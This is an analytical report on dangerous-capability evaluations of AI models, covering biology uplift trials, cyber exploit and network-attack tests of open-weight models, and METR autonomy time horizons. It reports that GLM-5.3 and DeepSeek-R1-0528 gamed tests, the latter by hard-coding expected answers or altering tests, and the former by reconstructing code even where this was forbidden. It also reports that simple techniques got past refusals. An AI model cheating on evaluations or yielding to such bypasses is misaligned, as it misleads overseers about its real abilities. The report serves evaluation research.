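OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). But in an eight-week laboratory trial in the summer of 2025, beginners who could consult o3 and other leading models completed the main tasks about as rarely as those who had only the internet. The biological thresholds concern how much a model helps people, so a trial like this is more direct evidence than a test score. However, the trial tested models available in mid-2025, and the open-weight models of late 2026 are stronger.

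### Why a model can beat experts and still fail a beginner

The expert who writes a benchmark question has already noticed the problem, picked out the relevant facts and described them in technical terms. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter, and may not recognise a wrong answer. Benchmarks also consist mostly of short tasks, whereas laboratory work can take weeks and requires manual skill.

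Some tests are closer to real work than others. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) rates the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) as much more informative than LAB-Bench or WMDP, because its questions target practical know-how. Ho and Berg are more doubtful about ProtocolQA, the LAB-Bench test that OpenAI weighted heavily in its assessment of gpt-oss, because its errors are planted in published protocols and a real user could look up the correct version.

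Novices do much better on written tests when they have a model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of computer-based tasks, and found that access raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study's headline figure of 4.16 times appears to be an odds ratio, since accuracy rose about 3.5 times. On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while expert virologists scored 22.1%. Novices can therefore get good answers from a model when someone else has written the question.

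### The Active Site trial

The research non-profit Active Site ran the largest test of whether this help carries over to the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. The researchers gave 77 of them internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only internet access.

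Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a short course on using AI models, but no protocols. They had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks together modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that can't replicate on its own. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

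The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. The table shows that result alongside the per-task rates from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | With models (%) | Internet only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| Core: keeping human cells alive over several generations | 69 | 55 |
| Core: assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) | 16 | 18 |
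| Core: producing the virus | 18 | 12 |
| Warm-up: measuring small volumes of liquid accurately | 82 | 78 |
| Extension: measuring the amount of RNA in a sample | 10 | 7 |

In the top row, four people succeeded with models and five without. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial can't rule out that models more than doubled beginners' chances or cut them by three quarters. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

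More sensitive analyses suggest a modest benefit. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI access made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI access also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and completed the cell-culture task about six days sooner. The researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

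Participants may also have used the models poorly. Of those with access, 40% never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But people who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, so encouraging heavier use might not have helped.

### Wrong advice in the cloning task

Molecular cloning was the only task on which the group with models did worse. In November 2026, SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis of that task, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). It used participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models to separate mistakes in planning from mistakes in the lab work.

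Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method for joining them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as having requested the correct materials, but many of them had also requested wrong pieces of DNA and then used those. Only 12 of the 56 completed the task, so the original count made it look as if most had failed for lack of hands-on skill.

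Rodriguez and colleagues counted what people had used in their last attempt. Of the 60 who requested any materials, 27 used the wrong combination and four more used the wrong method. That left 29 with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage may therefore have been as high as 41%, about twice the 21% based on the original count.

The transcripts showed that the models often gave incorrect advice. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle poorly written prompts much better. The improvement with prompts could matter a great deal to beginners, who often don't know how to describe their problem.

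As a rough illustration, if all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people with models (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because people who worked out the right plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory. The finding about 2026 models also concerns only the quality of their advice, so it doesn't show how many beginners could follow the better advice successfully.

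### How much depends on tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to put into words and that people usually learn by practice, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skills, including muscle memory that AI models can't acquire by reading, come from hands-on mentorship. If a lack of tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, even perfect written advice would do little for a novice.

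The reanalysis weakens the support that the Active Site result at first seemed to give that explanation. Of the 48 people with models who requested materials for cloning and failed, 31 had a plan that couldn't have worked. The cell-culture results also fit the explanation badly. Cell culture relies on sterile technique and visual judgement, which people traditionally learn from a mentor, yet 55% of beginners managed the task with only the internet. In Anthropic's small laboratory pilot in 2024, everyone also did surprisingly well, although the protocols were fairly basic.

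Hands-on skill still matters. At least 17 people had a workable plan for cloning but still failed, and about a fifth of all participants never met the standard for measuring liquids. Experienced scientists also seem to get less help from AI in the laboratory than in their other work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found this difference, even though researchers use AI a lot.

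Automation could remove some of the manual work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that a laboratory robot successfully joined pieces of DNA using instructions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. A misuser would need less manual skill with such a robot, but would still need access to one.

### Trials that grade written plans

Laboratory trials are slow, so developers more often have experts grade written plans, as in the Claude Opus 4 trial that contributed to the ASL-3 decision. Each group had 8 to 10 people, and Anthropic reports these average scores:

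| Group | Score (%) | Multiple of the control group's score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25 ± 13 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42 ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63 ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided beforehand that a multiple of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk, and that 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable. Opus 4's multiple was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out the danger. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure.

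Ho and Berg criticise these limits because Anthropic didn't explain where they came from or publish the grading scheme. They also point out that five times the control group's 25% would be 125%. If scores can't exceed 100%, the highest possible multiple was 4, so even a perfect set of plans would have fallen short of the level Anthropic associated with significant additional risk.

Multiples are also unstable when the control group is small and scores low. If the ± 13 is the margin of error on the control group's average, the true average could be from 12% to 38%. A score of 63% would then be between 1.7 and 5.3 times as high, a range that includes both of Anthropic's limits. Ho and Berg nonetheless agreed that Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3, because the evidence didn't rule out the risk.

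### Trials of newer models

In 2026, Anthropic ran a similar trial with Claude Mythos Preview, in which people wrote virology protocols. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the model's system card, reports an average of 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, compared with 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. The participants were biologists with PhDs, so the trial is better evidence about help to specialists than about help to beginners.

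The only published 2026 trial of this kind to use open-weight models appears to be Reflection AI's comparison of Beam with Kimi K3, in which 17 of 20 participants scored zero. Kimi K3 has high test scores, so there was still a gap between test scores and help to beginners in a leading open-weight model. However, the participants had no scientific background, while the thresholds concern people with some basic technical training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with university-level training in biology may gain more from models than complete novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and check the answers.

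Other developers of open-weight models have published little on this. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed no trials for DeepSeek or Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Reflection has started laboratory trials for more capable models. These trials could provide the first such evidence about an open-weight model.

### Two readings of the laboratory result

The Active Site trial included Claude Opus 4, so its result bears directly on Anthropic's decision to give that model stronger safeguards. One interpretation is that developers are reacting too early. They added safeguards because of high test scores and better written plans, and models of the same generation then made no clear difference in a laboratory. The METR article, by the trial's co-author Luca Righetti, reports that the result surprised most experts and led several to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. If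 they were right, an open-weight model that merely matches Opus 4 probably still can't give novices meaningful help. The error would then lie in the test scores that developers treat as a warning, not in the wording of the thresholds, which already refers to help for people.

The other interpretation is that newer models have overtaken the ones in the trial. The reanalysis supports this for the cloning task, where bad advice caused many of the failures and newer models give better advice. Anthropic's firmer judgement about its newer models also supports it. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that this firmer judgement began no later than Claude Mythos 5.

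There is good evidence that 2026 models would help beginners more with planning, but weak evidence that they would help more with bench work. The 2025 result also does not prove that the earlier precautions were unnecessary. About one in 15 beginners completed the core tasks with only the internet, and the trial could easily have missed a doubling of that rate.

Repeating the trial with current models would most clearly settle the disagreement. If many more people completed the core tasks in the model group than in the internet group, the 2025 result would be out of date. If the models' advice was now correct but completion rates stayed the same, hands-on skill would be the main limit, and high test scores would be a poor reason to think a threshold was near. The trial would need about 100 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a tripling of the completion rate from 6.6%, and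 about 300 per group to detect a doubling.

A repeat of the 2025 trial would be more useful if researchers gave different groups models with different test scores, including an open-weight model with its refusals removed, to see whether higher scores lead to more completed tasks. It would also help to train some participants thoroughly in using the models. If those participants did much better, the original trial probably underestimated what a patient misuser could achieve. METR puts the cost of that trial at $1.9 million and notes that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. The main constraint is a shortage of people who can run such studies.

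Righetti proposes running laboratory trials about every six months, alongside quicker tests of each new model. He notes that this works only if a developer can strengthen a model's safeguards after a worrying result, which isn't possible once the weights are public. Trial results may also come too late. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after their trial ended. By then Moonshot AI had already released Kimi K2.5, whose dual-use abilities were similar to those of closed models newer than any in the trial.

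## What cyber tests of open-weight models show

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from August 2026, builds working exploits about as often as Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had restricted in April because of that ability. An exploit is code or input that uses a flaw in a program to make it do what an attacker wants. By most estimates, open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities and are weakest at attacks that take many steps.

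Cyber tests are more direct than biological ones. A tester can have a model attack a practice system and see whether the attack works, without needing novice participants or a laboratory.

### Three kinds of test

Narrow tasks each test one skill, such as breaking weak encryption or figuring out how a program works without its source code. AISI used 70 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty in its July 2026 comparison of open and closed models. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, while the hardest eight usually require an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at every task.

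ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests exploit development using 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. A program checks for 16 milestones, from reaching the flawed code to running any code the attacker chooses (arbitrary code execution). The score is the percentage of milestones the model achieves across all 41 flaws, so a model can score 30% without finishing a single exploit. Because the model is told where the flaw is, ExploitBench doesn't measure the ability to find new ones.

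Simulated networks, or cyber ranges, test whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with a foothold in the network and must complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No defenders or security software interfere with the attack, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alerts. The designers also made sure that a route to the goal exists, which a real attacker can't count on.

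### The lag up to June 2026

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models used easier tests: Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, and CVE-Bench, which tests whether models can exploit known flaws in web applications. These tests distinguished well between models at the time. In a later comparison of seven models, CAISI reported scores from 16.7% to 73.5% on Cybench and from 26.7% to 66.7% on CVE-Bench. By July 2026, CAISI had moved on to harder tests and listed Cybench and CVE-Bench as historical benchmarks, which help to place older models on its charts.

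AISI tested open-weight models internally during 2025 and found that those released between January and September were 6 to 10 months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities. In July 2026 it published an estimate of 4 to 7 months, based on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. But the expert level had only eight tasks, so a single task changes a model's score there by 12.5 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. When AISI repeated the comparison with 96 tasks and 20 times as much computation per task, the open-weight models matched the same closed models.

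Both models did worse on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier in cyber even when released. DeepSeek's lag on this test was therefore longer than AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months.

AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also can't tell from these results whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for a particular step or because it loses track of a long plan.

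The open models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 full runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts help if failures are random, but not if the model gets stuck in the same place every time. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so actual costs may differ.

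CAISI also found, in its own tests, that GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.6 in cyber ability. That implies a lag of about four months, two months shorter than CAISI found for the model's overall ability. CAISI's scores also show how far ahead the newest closed models were. CTF-Archive is a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges. All figures are percentages.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
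|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 |

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the British and American institutes tested it together before the weights came out. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts the model clearly above GLM-5.2 and well below the leading closed models:

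| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score (%) | 24 | 32 | 76 |
| Flaws on which the model achieved arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The closed models' score and GLM-5.2's zero come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which describes the assessment's charts. About two weeks earlier, CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 three points lower on ExploitBench, so small differences between runs mean little, but the differences in the table are far larger than three points.

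Kimi K3's failure in all 41 attempts is the most informative result. It made partial progress on many flaws but never used one to take full control of the program, which is what makes an exploit valuable to an attacker. A model with a true success rate of 7% would still have about a one in twenty chance of failing every attempt, so Kimi K3 may be able to succeed occasionally. Its true success rate is certainly far below the leaders' rate of about one in two.

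On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. If each attempt had an independent one in ten chance of success, an attacker would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. That is feasible against many poorly monitored networks, but a defended company would probably notice long before the last attempt.

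Kimi K3 was closer to April's closed models than the averages suggest. *AISI Evaluates OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber Capabilities* (ypyl, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 finished AISI's simulated corporate attack in two of ten attempts, which is statistically indistinguishable from Kimi K3's one in ten. Judged by complete runs alone, Kimi K3 was about three months behind GPT-5.5, but it hadn't caught up with the leading models on complete exploits.

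The assessment was preliminary. The institutes ran only a selection of tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, and CAISI based its estimate of the model's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone.

The security firm Irregular tested Kimi K3 on its own servers and found the same mix of strengths and weaknesses. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports strong results on short technical tasks and the first success by any open-weight model on CyScenarioBench, a set of attacks with many stages that depend on one another. GLM-5.2 had solved none of these attacks. On Irregular's hardest tests, which involve open-ended research into flaws in real software, Kimi K3 made progress but produced no confirmed result.

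### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It held back the weights for two weeks of further safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and the model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement to post-training, the further training that follows the long first phase. Z.ai writes that cyber ability grew faster than it expected and that scores on exploitation benchmarks more than doubled.

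GLM-5.3 shows that post-training can add a great deal of hacking ability to a stronger base model than gpt-oss. This makes OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, in which extra cyber training hardly helped, less reassuring. Z.ai has more expertise than most attackers, but anyone with a strong model's weights now starts from a much better position than OpenAI's simulated adversary did.

ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) gives Z.ai's own score for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench as 54.4%, close to the 57.2% CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, although the two teams may have run the test differently. Z.ai also reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, another public test of work with software vulnerabilities, where the closed model Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. Z.ai and its partners reported 2,436 verified flaws in 269 real software projects.

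Outsiders have since confirmed much of this. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In Anthropic's direct comparison, GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview produced 56 (14%), according to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Chance could easily explain the difference.

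Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued publicly that releases like GLM-5.3 are dangerous, so it had some interest in finding the model capable. But it also had a commercial interest in finding its own model better, and the result agrees with the other evidence. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help, and concludes that GLM-5.3 has strong abilities of the same kind.

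GLM-5.3 did less well at complete attacks. It finished three of 13 CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once, which was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished nine of ten in a separate assessment, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The two sets of scenarios were not identical, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

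Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which could help it spot what had changed. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model kept doing this in separate tests that explicitly forbade it. Scores on Irregular's test and many like it can therefore overstate a model's skill at finding new flaws. Closed models also reconstruct code from memory, so it is unclear how this affects the measured lag between open and closed models. Remembering the original code can't explain the flaws Z.ai's team found in real software, because the version the model remembers contains those flaws too.

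Trained refusals did little to limit any of these models. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-development tasks whose wording didn't reveal a bad purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's scenarios. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

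### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro was the most capable open-weight model in general ability at the end of 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI reduced the model's offensive cyber ability before releasing it. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) calls the company's description of how it measured and cut the model's exploit skills unusually frank for a product launch, but notes that outsiders could not check the figures until the weights were available. Nobody appears to have independently assessed the model's cyber ability since the weights were released on 4 November.

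It is doubtful that the reduction will last. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (2026) describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training and reports that it outscores GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of command-line work, which hacking also relies on. The general skills are therefore still there, and post-training can add a lot of cyber ability to them, as it did with GLM-5.3. Safeguards added late in training also rarely survive further training. A test in which someone tries to restore the missing ability would show whether the reduction lasts.

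Even a lasting reduction would only keep Kimi K3.1 Pro from adding to the problem, since anyone can still download GLM-5.3.

### Why the estimates differ

| Open-weight model | Assessor | Kind of test | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Narrow tasks | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Simulated network | More than 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Narrow tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated network | Just under 7 |
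| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Combined cyber score | About 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | Cyber assessment | About 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | Cyber index | 6–7 |

The choice of tasks explains part of the spread. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Semgrep and Graphistry, found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at finding vulnerabilities and investigating incidents. These are narrower tasks than attacking a network. The ranking of the leading closed models also varies by test. Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench but slightly behind it on CTF-Archive, so an open-weight model's lag behind "the frontier" depends on which of the two does better on the test used.

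Open models consistently fall further behind closed ones as tasks get longer. Irregular attributes the remaining gap mainly to reliability over long operations, and less to basic security knowledge. Kimi K3's success on CyScenarioBench fits this explanation. It was the first by an open-weight model, and came more than seven months after the December 2025 release of GPT-5.2, the first closed model to solve any of these scenarios. However, Kimi K3 failed to complete any exploit even though it could sometimes sustain a network attack from start to finish, which suggests that long-task reliability isn't the whole explanation.

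The two estimates for GLM-5.3 may differ partly because the assessors counted from different dates. Mythos Preview was about four months old when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, and about six months old when Barry published Epoch AI's estimate on 16 October. Two assessors who both judged GLM-5.3 level with Mythos Preview could therefore report gaps of four and six months. Epoch AI's index may also weight abilities differently from CAISI's tests.

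The largest complication is the jump in April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 advanced the frontier. AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months describes how quickly open models caught up before that jump, because GLM-5.2 matched closed models released no later than February. GLM-5.3 repeated the jump in exploit development, and its weights were public less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That is a single case and covers only one kind of ability. No published result shows an open-weight model completing full network attacks as reliably as the best closed models did in July.

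### How the results compare with the High threshold

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. As with ChatGPT agent in biology, it did so as a precaution, without having found that the model reached the threshold. It has rated later models High and has rated Astra Critical. Anthropic's policy has no separate cyber threshold, so its models carry no equivalent label, but the company limited Mythos Preview to trusted defenders when it announced the model.

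Open-weight models have probably reached the level of GPT-5.3-Codex. GLM-5.2 had matched it on AISI's narrow tasks by June. The comparison is less certain for longer attacks, where GLM-5.2 only matched a model from November 2025. But Kimi K3 has since completed a simulated network attack, which no model from February seems to have done. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that GPT-5.5 was only the second model to complete one of AISI's simulations, after Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 is also far better at exploits than GLM-5.2.

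One of the two ways a model can meet the definition of High is to automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets. The evidence that any open-weight model can do this is weak, because no published range test of an open-weight model, including The Last Ones, had active defenders, and GLM-5.3 failed most of Irregular's scenarios.

The other way to meet OpenAI's threshold is to automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice, and there is a strong case that GLM-5.3 does this. Z.ai's partners used it to find flaws in widely used software, and it built exploits about as often as Mythos Preview. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that it also produced working exploits for Firefox from published security fixes. It is less clear how much human help it needed to find the flaws, which matters because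 the definition requires automation. No developer or institute appears to have formally judged GLM-5.3 against the threshold, but a developer applying the same precaution that OpenAI applied to GPT-5.3-Codex would find it hard to give GLM-5.3 a lower rating.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before using their models with the strongest exploit skills, whereas Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the permissive MIT licence. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, cited by Blanco, observed that by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model. Lambert considers this a reason to doubt the case for banning open models. The absence of publicly linked attacks counts against predictions of immediate, conspicuous damage, but it is weaker evidence about quieter misuse, because victims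 often discover intrusions late and usually can't tell which model an attacker ran on private machines.

GLM-5.3 has some of the skills that earned Astra a Critical rating, but it completed less than a quarter of Irregular's scenarios, compared with nine-tenths for Astra.

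## What tests of autonomy and AI research ability show

The best open-weight models of 2025 were about eight months behind closed ones on METR's tests of long software tasks. As of August 2026, METR's public log listed no results for newer open-weight models. There is therefore much less evidence about the autonomy and AI research ability of the 2026 GLM and Kimi models than about their biology and cyber capabilities.

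### What the thresholds concern

Tests of autonomy cover the abilities a model would need to cause harm with little human direction: working unsupervised for long periods, acquiring money or computing power, and copying itself to other machines. A related concern is that models could speed up AI research, including work on their own successors. Of these abilities, OpenAI and Anthropic now set formal thresholds only for speeding up AI research.

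The developer of a closed model can cut off an agent that misbehaves and study the logs afterwards. After OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks in 2026, the company invited METR to investigate, and METR published an account of the agents' behaviour and reasoning. If those agents had run on a downloaded model, only the person running them could have switched them off, and there might have been no logs.

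The need for hardware still limits what a lone actor can do. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 would need at least 35 data-centre cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At an illustrative $2 per card per hour, running it would cost about $50,000 a month, before any experiments. The larger gpt-oss model fits on one such card but is much less capable. A government or a rival AI company could get the hardware far more easily.

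### How a time horizon is calculated

METR's main measure of autonomy is the time horizon, the length of task a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines task length as the time a human expert takes. Models are typically several times faster than experts on the tasks they complete.

METR pays skilled people to do many of the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

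*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a human needs for a task, *p* is the model's chance of completing it, *h* is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. CAISI uses the same kind of curve for general ability, but here the difficulty is the logarithm of human time.

The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 had a time horizon of 31 minutes. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it should succeed four times in five, was just under four minutes. On the same curve, it would complete about one in five tasks that take a person just over four hours.

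But retrying doesn't always help. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. Someone with unlimited private attempts would gain only on the remaining third.

### Open-weight models on METR's tests

METR ran six DeepSeek and Qwen models eight times each on 131 tasks and published the results in June 2025. It concluded that the DeepSeek models of mid-2025 performed similarly to the leading closed models of late 2024. METR added results for gpt-oss-120b that August and for Kimi K2 Thinking in November.

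Each open-weight model's lag is the number of months between its release and that of the most recent record-setting closed model it matched. The table uses METR's original set of tasks throughout.

| Open-weight model | Time horizon (minutes) | Best closed model at the time (minutes) | Closed model matched | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 18 | o1 (39) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 6.2 |
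| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 27 | o1 (39) | o1-preview, September 2024 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, May 2025 | 31 | o3 (92) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), October 2024 | 7.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | 45 | Grok 4 (109) | o1, December 2024 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 58 | GPT-5 (138) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 8.4 |

Qwen2.5-72B, released in September 2024, was much further behind. Its five-minute time horizon was about the same as that of the original GPT-4, which was 18 months older.

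The lags from DeepSeek-V3 onwards are consistent with the general gap of four to eight months that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates from external data. The low value for DeepSeek-R1 fits *How far behind are open models?*, which finds that the gap was smallest around that model's release. The lag in the table roughly doubles within a year after R1.

The individual lags are uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1-0528's time horizon runs from 13 to 64 minutes. Comparing that range with the closed models' best estimates gives lags from about three months to more than twelve. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, since all the models attempted largely the same tasks and an unusually hard set would lower every model's horizon. Small revisions to the estimates can also change the lags. METR's later figures put Claude 3.5 Sonnet a minute ahead of DeepSeek-V3 instead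 of level with it, which would lengthen V3's lag to about seven and a half months.

METR may have underestimated the DeepSeek and Qwen models because it spent roughly one working day trying to get the best performance out of each, less than it had spent on some earlier models. It also found 15 attempts by DeepSeek-R1-0528 to cheat, typically by writing the expected answers into its code or altering the tests. METR gave a score of zero to the runs its monitor flagged.

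### Why there is no comparable figure for 2026

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and doubled the number that take people eight hours or more. It recalculated time horizons for only 14 of its 33 models, and all 14 were closed. One reason it left models out was that they were far from the frontier when released.

Figures from the old and new tasks shouldn't be compared directly. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes on the new tasks, although the model hadn't changed. Kimi K2 Thinking's horizon was 58 minutes on the old tasks, so using GPT-5's new figure would make its horizon look 3.7 times as long as Kimi's instead of 2.4 times.

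On the new tasks, closed models' horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and about every 89 days since 2024. At the slower rate, a lag of eight months means that the best closed model can handle tasks about three and a half times as long as the best open model can. At the faster rate, the same lag means tasks about seven times as long.

The new tasks were soon too easy as well. METR warned in May 2026 that it couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and it put Claude Mythos Preview at or above that limit. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Once open-weight models pass the 16-hour limit, these tasks may no longer show how far behind they are.

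The time horizons of open-weight models can still be estimated roughly. If Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November 2026, was eight months behind the best closed models, it would be level with the best one of early March, Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR put at about 12 hours. The estimate for GLM-5.2 is shorter, at about six and a half hours, because CAISI judged it similar in general ability to GPT-5.2, which has a horizon of that length. Neither estimate replaces a test, particularly as open-weight models have fallen further behind on long cyber tasks than on short ones.

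### How well the measure reflects real work

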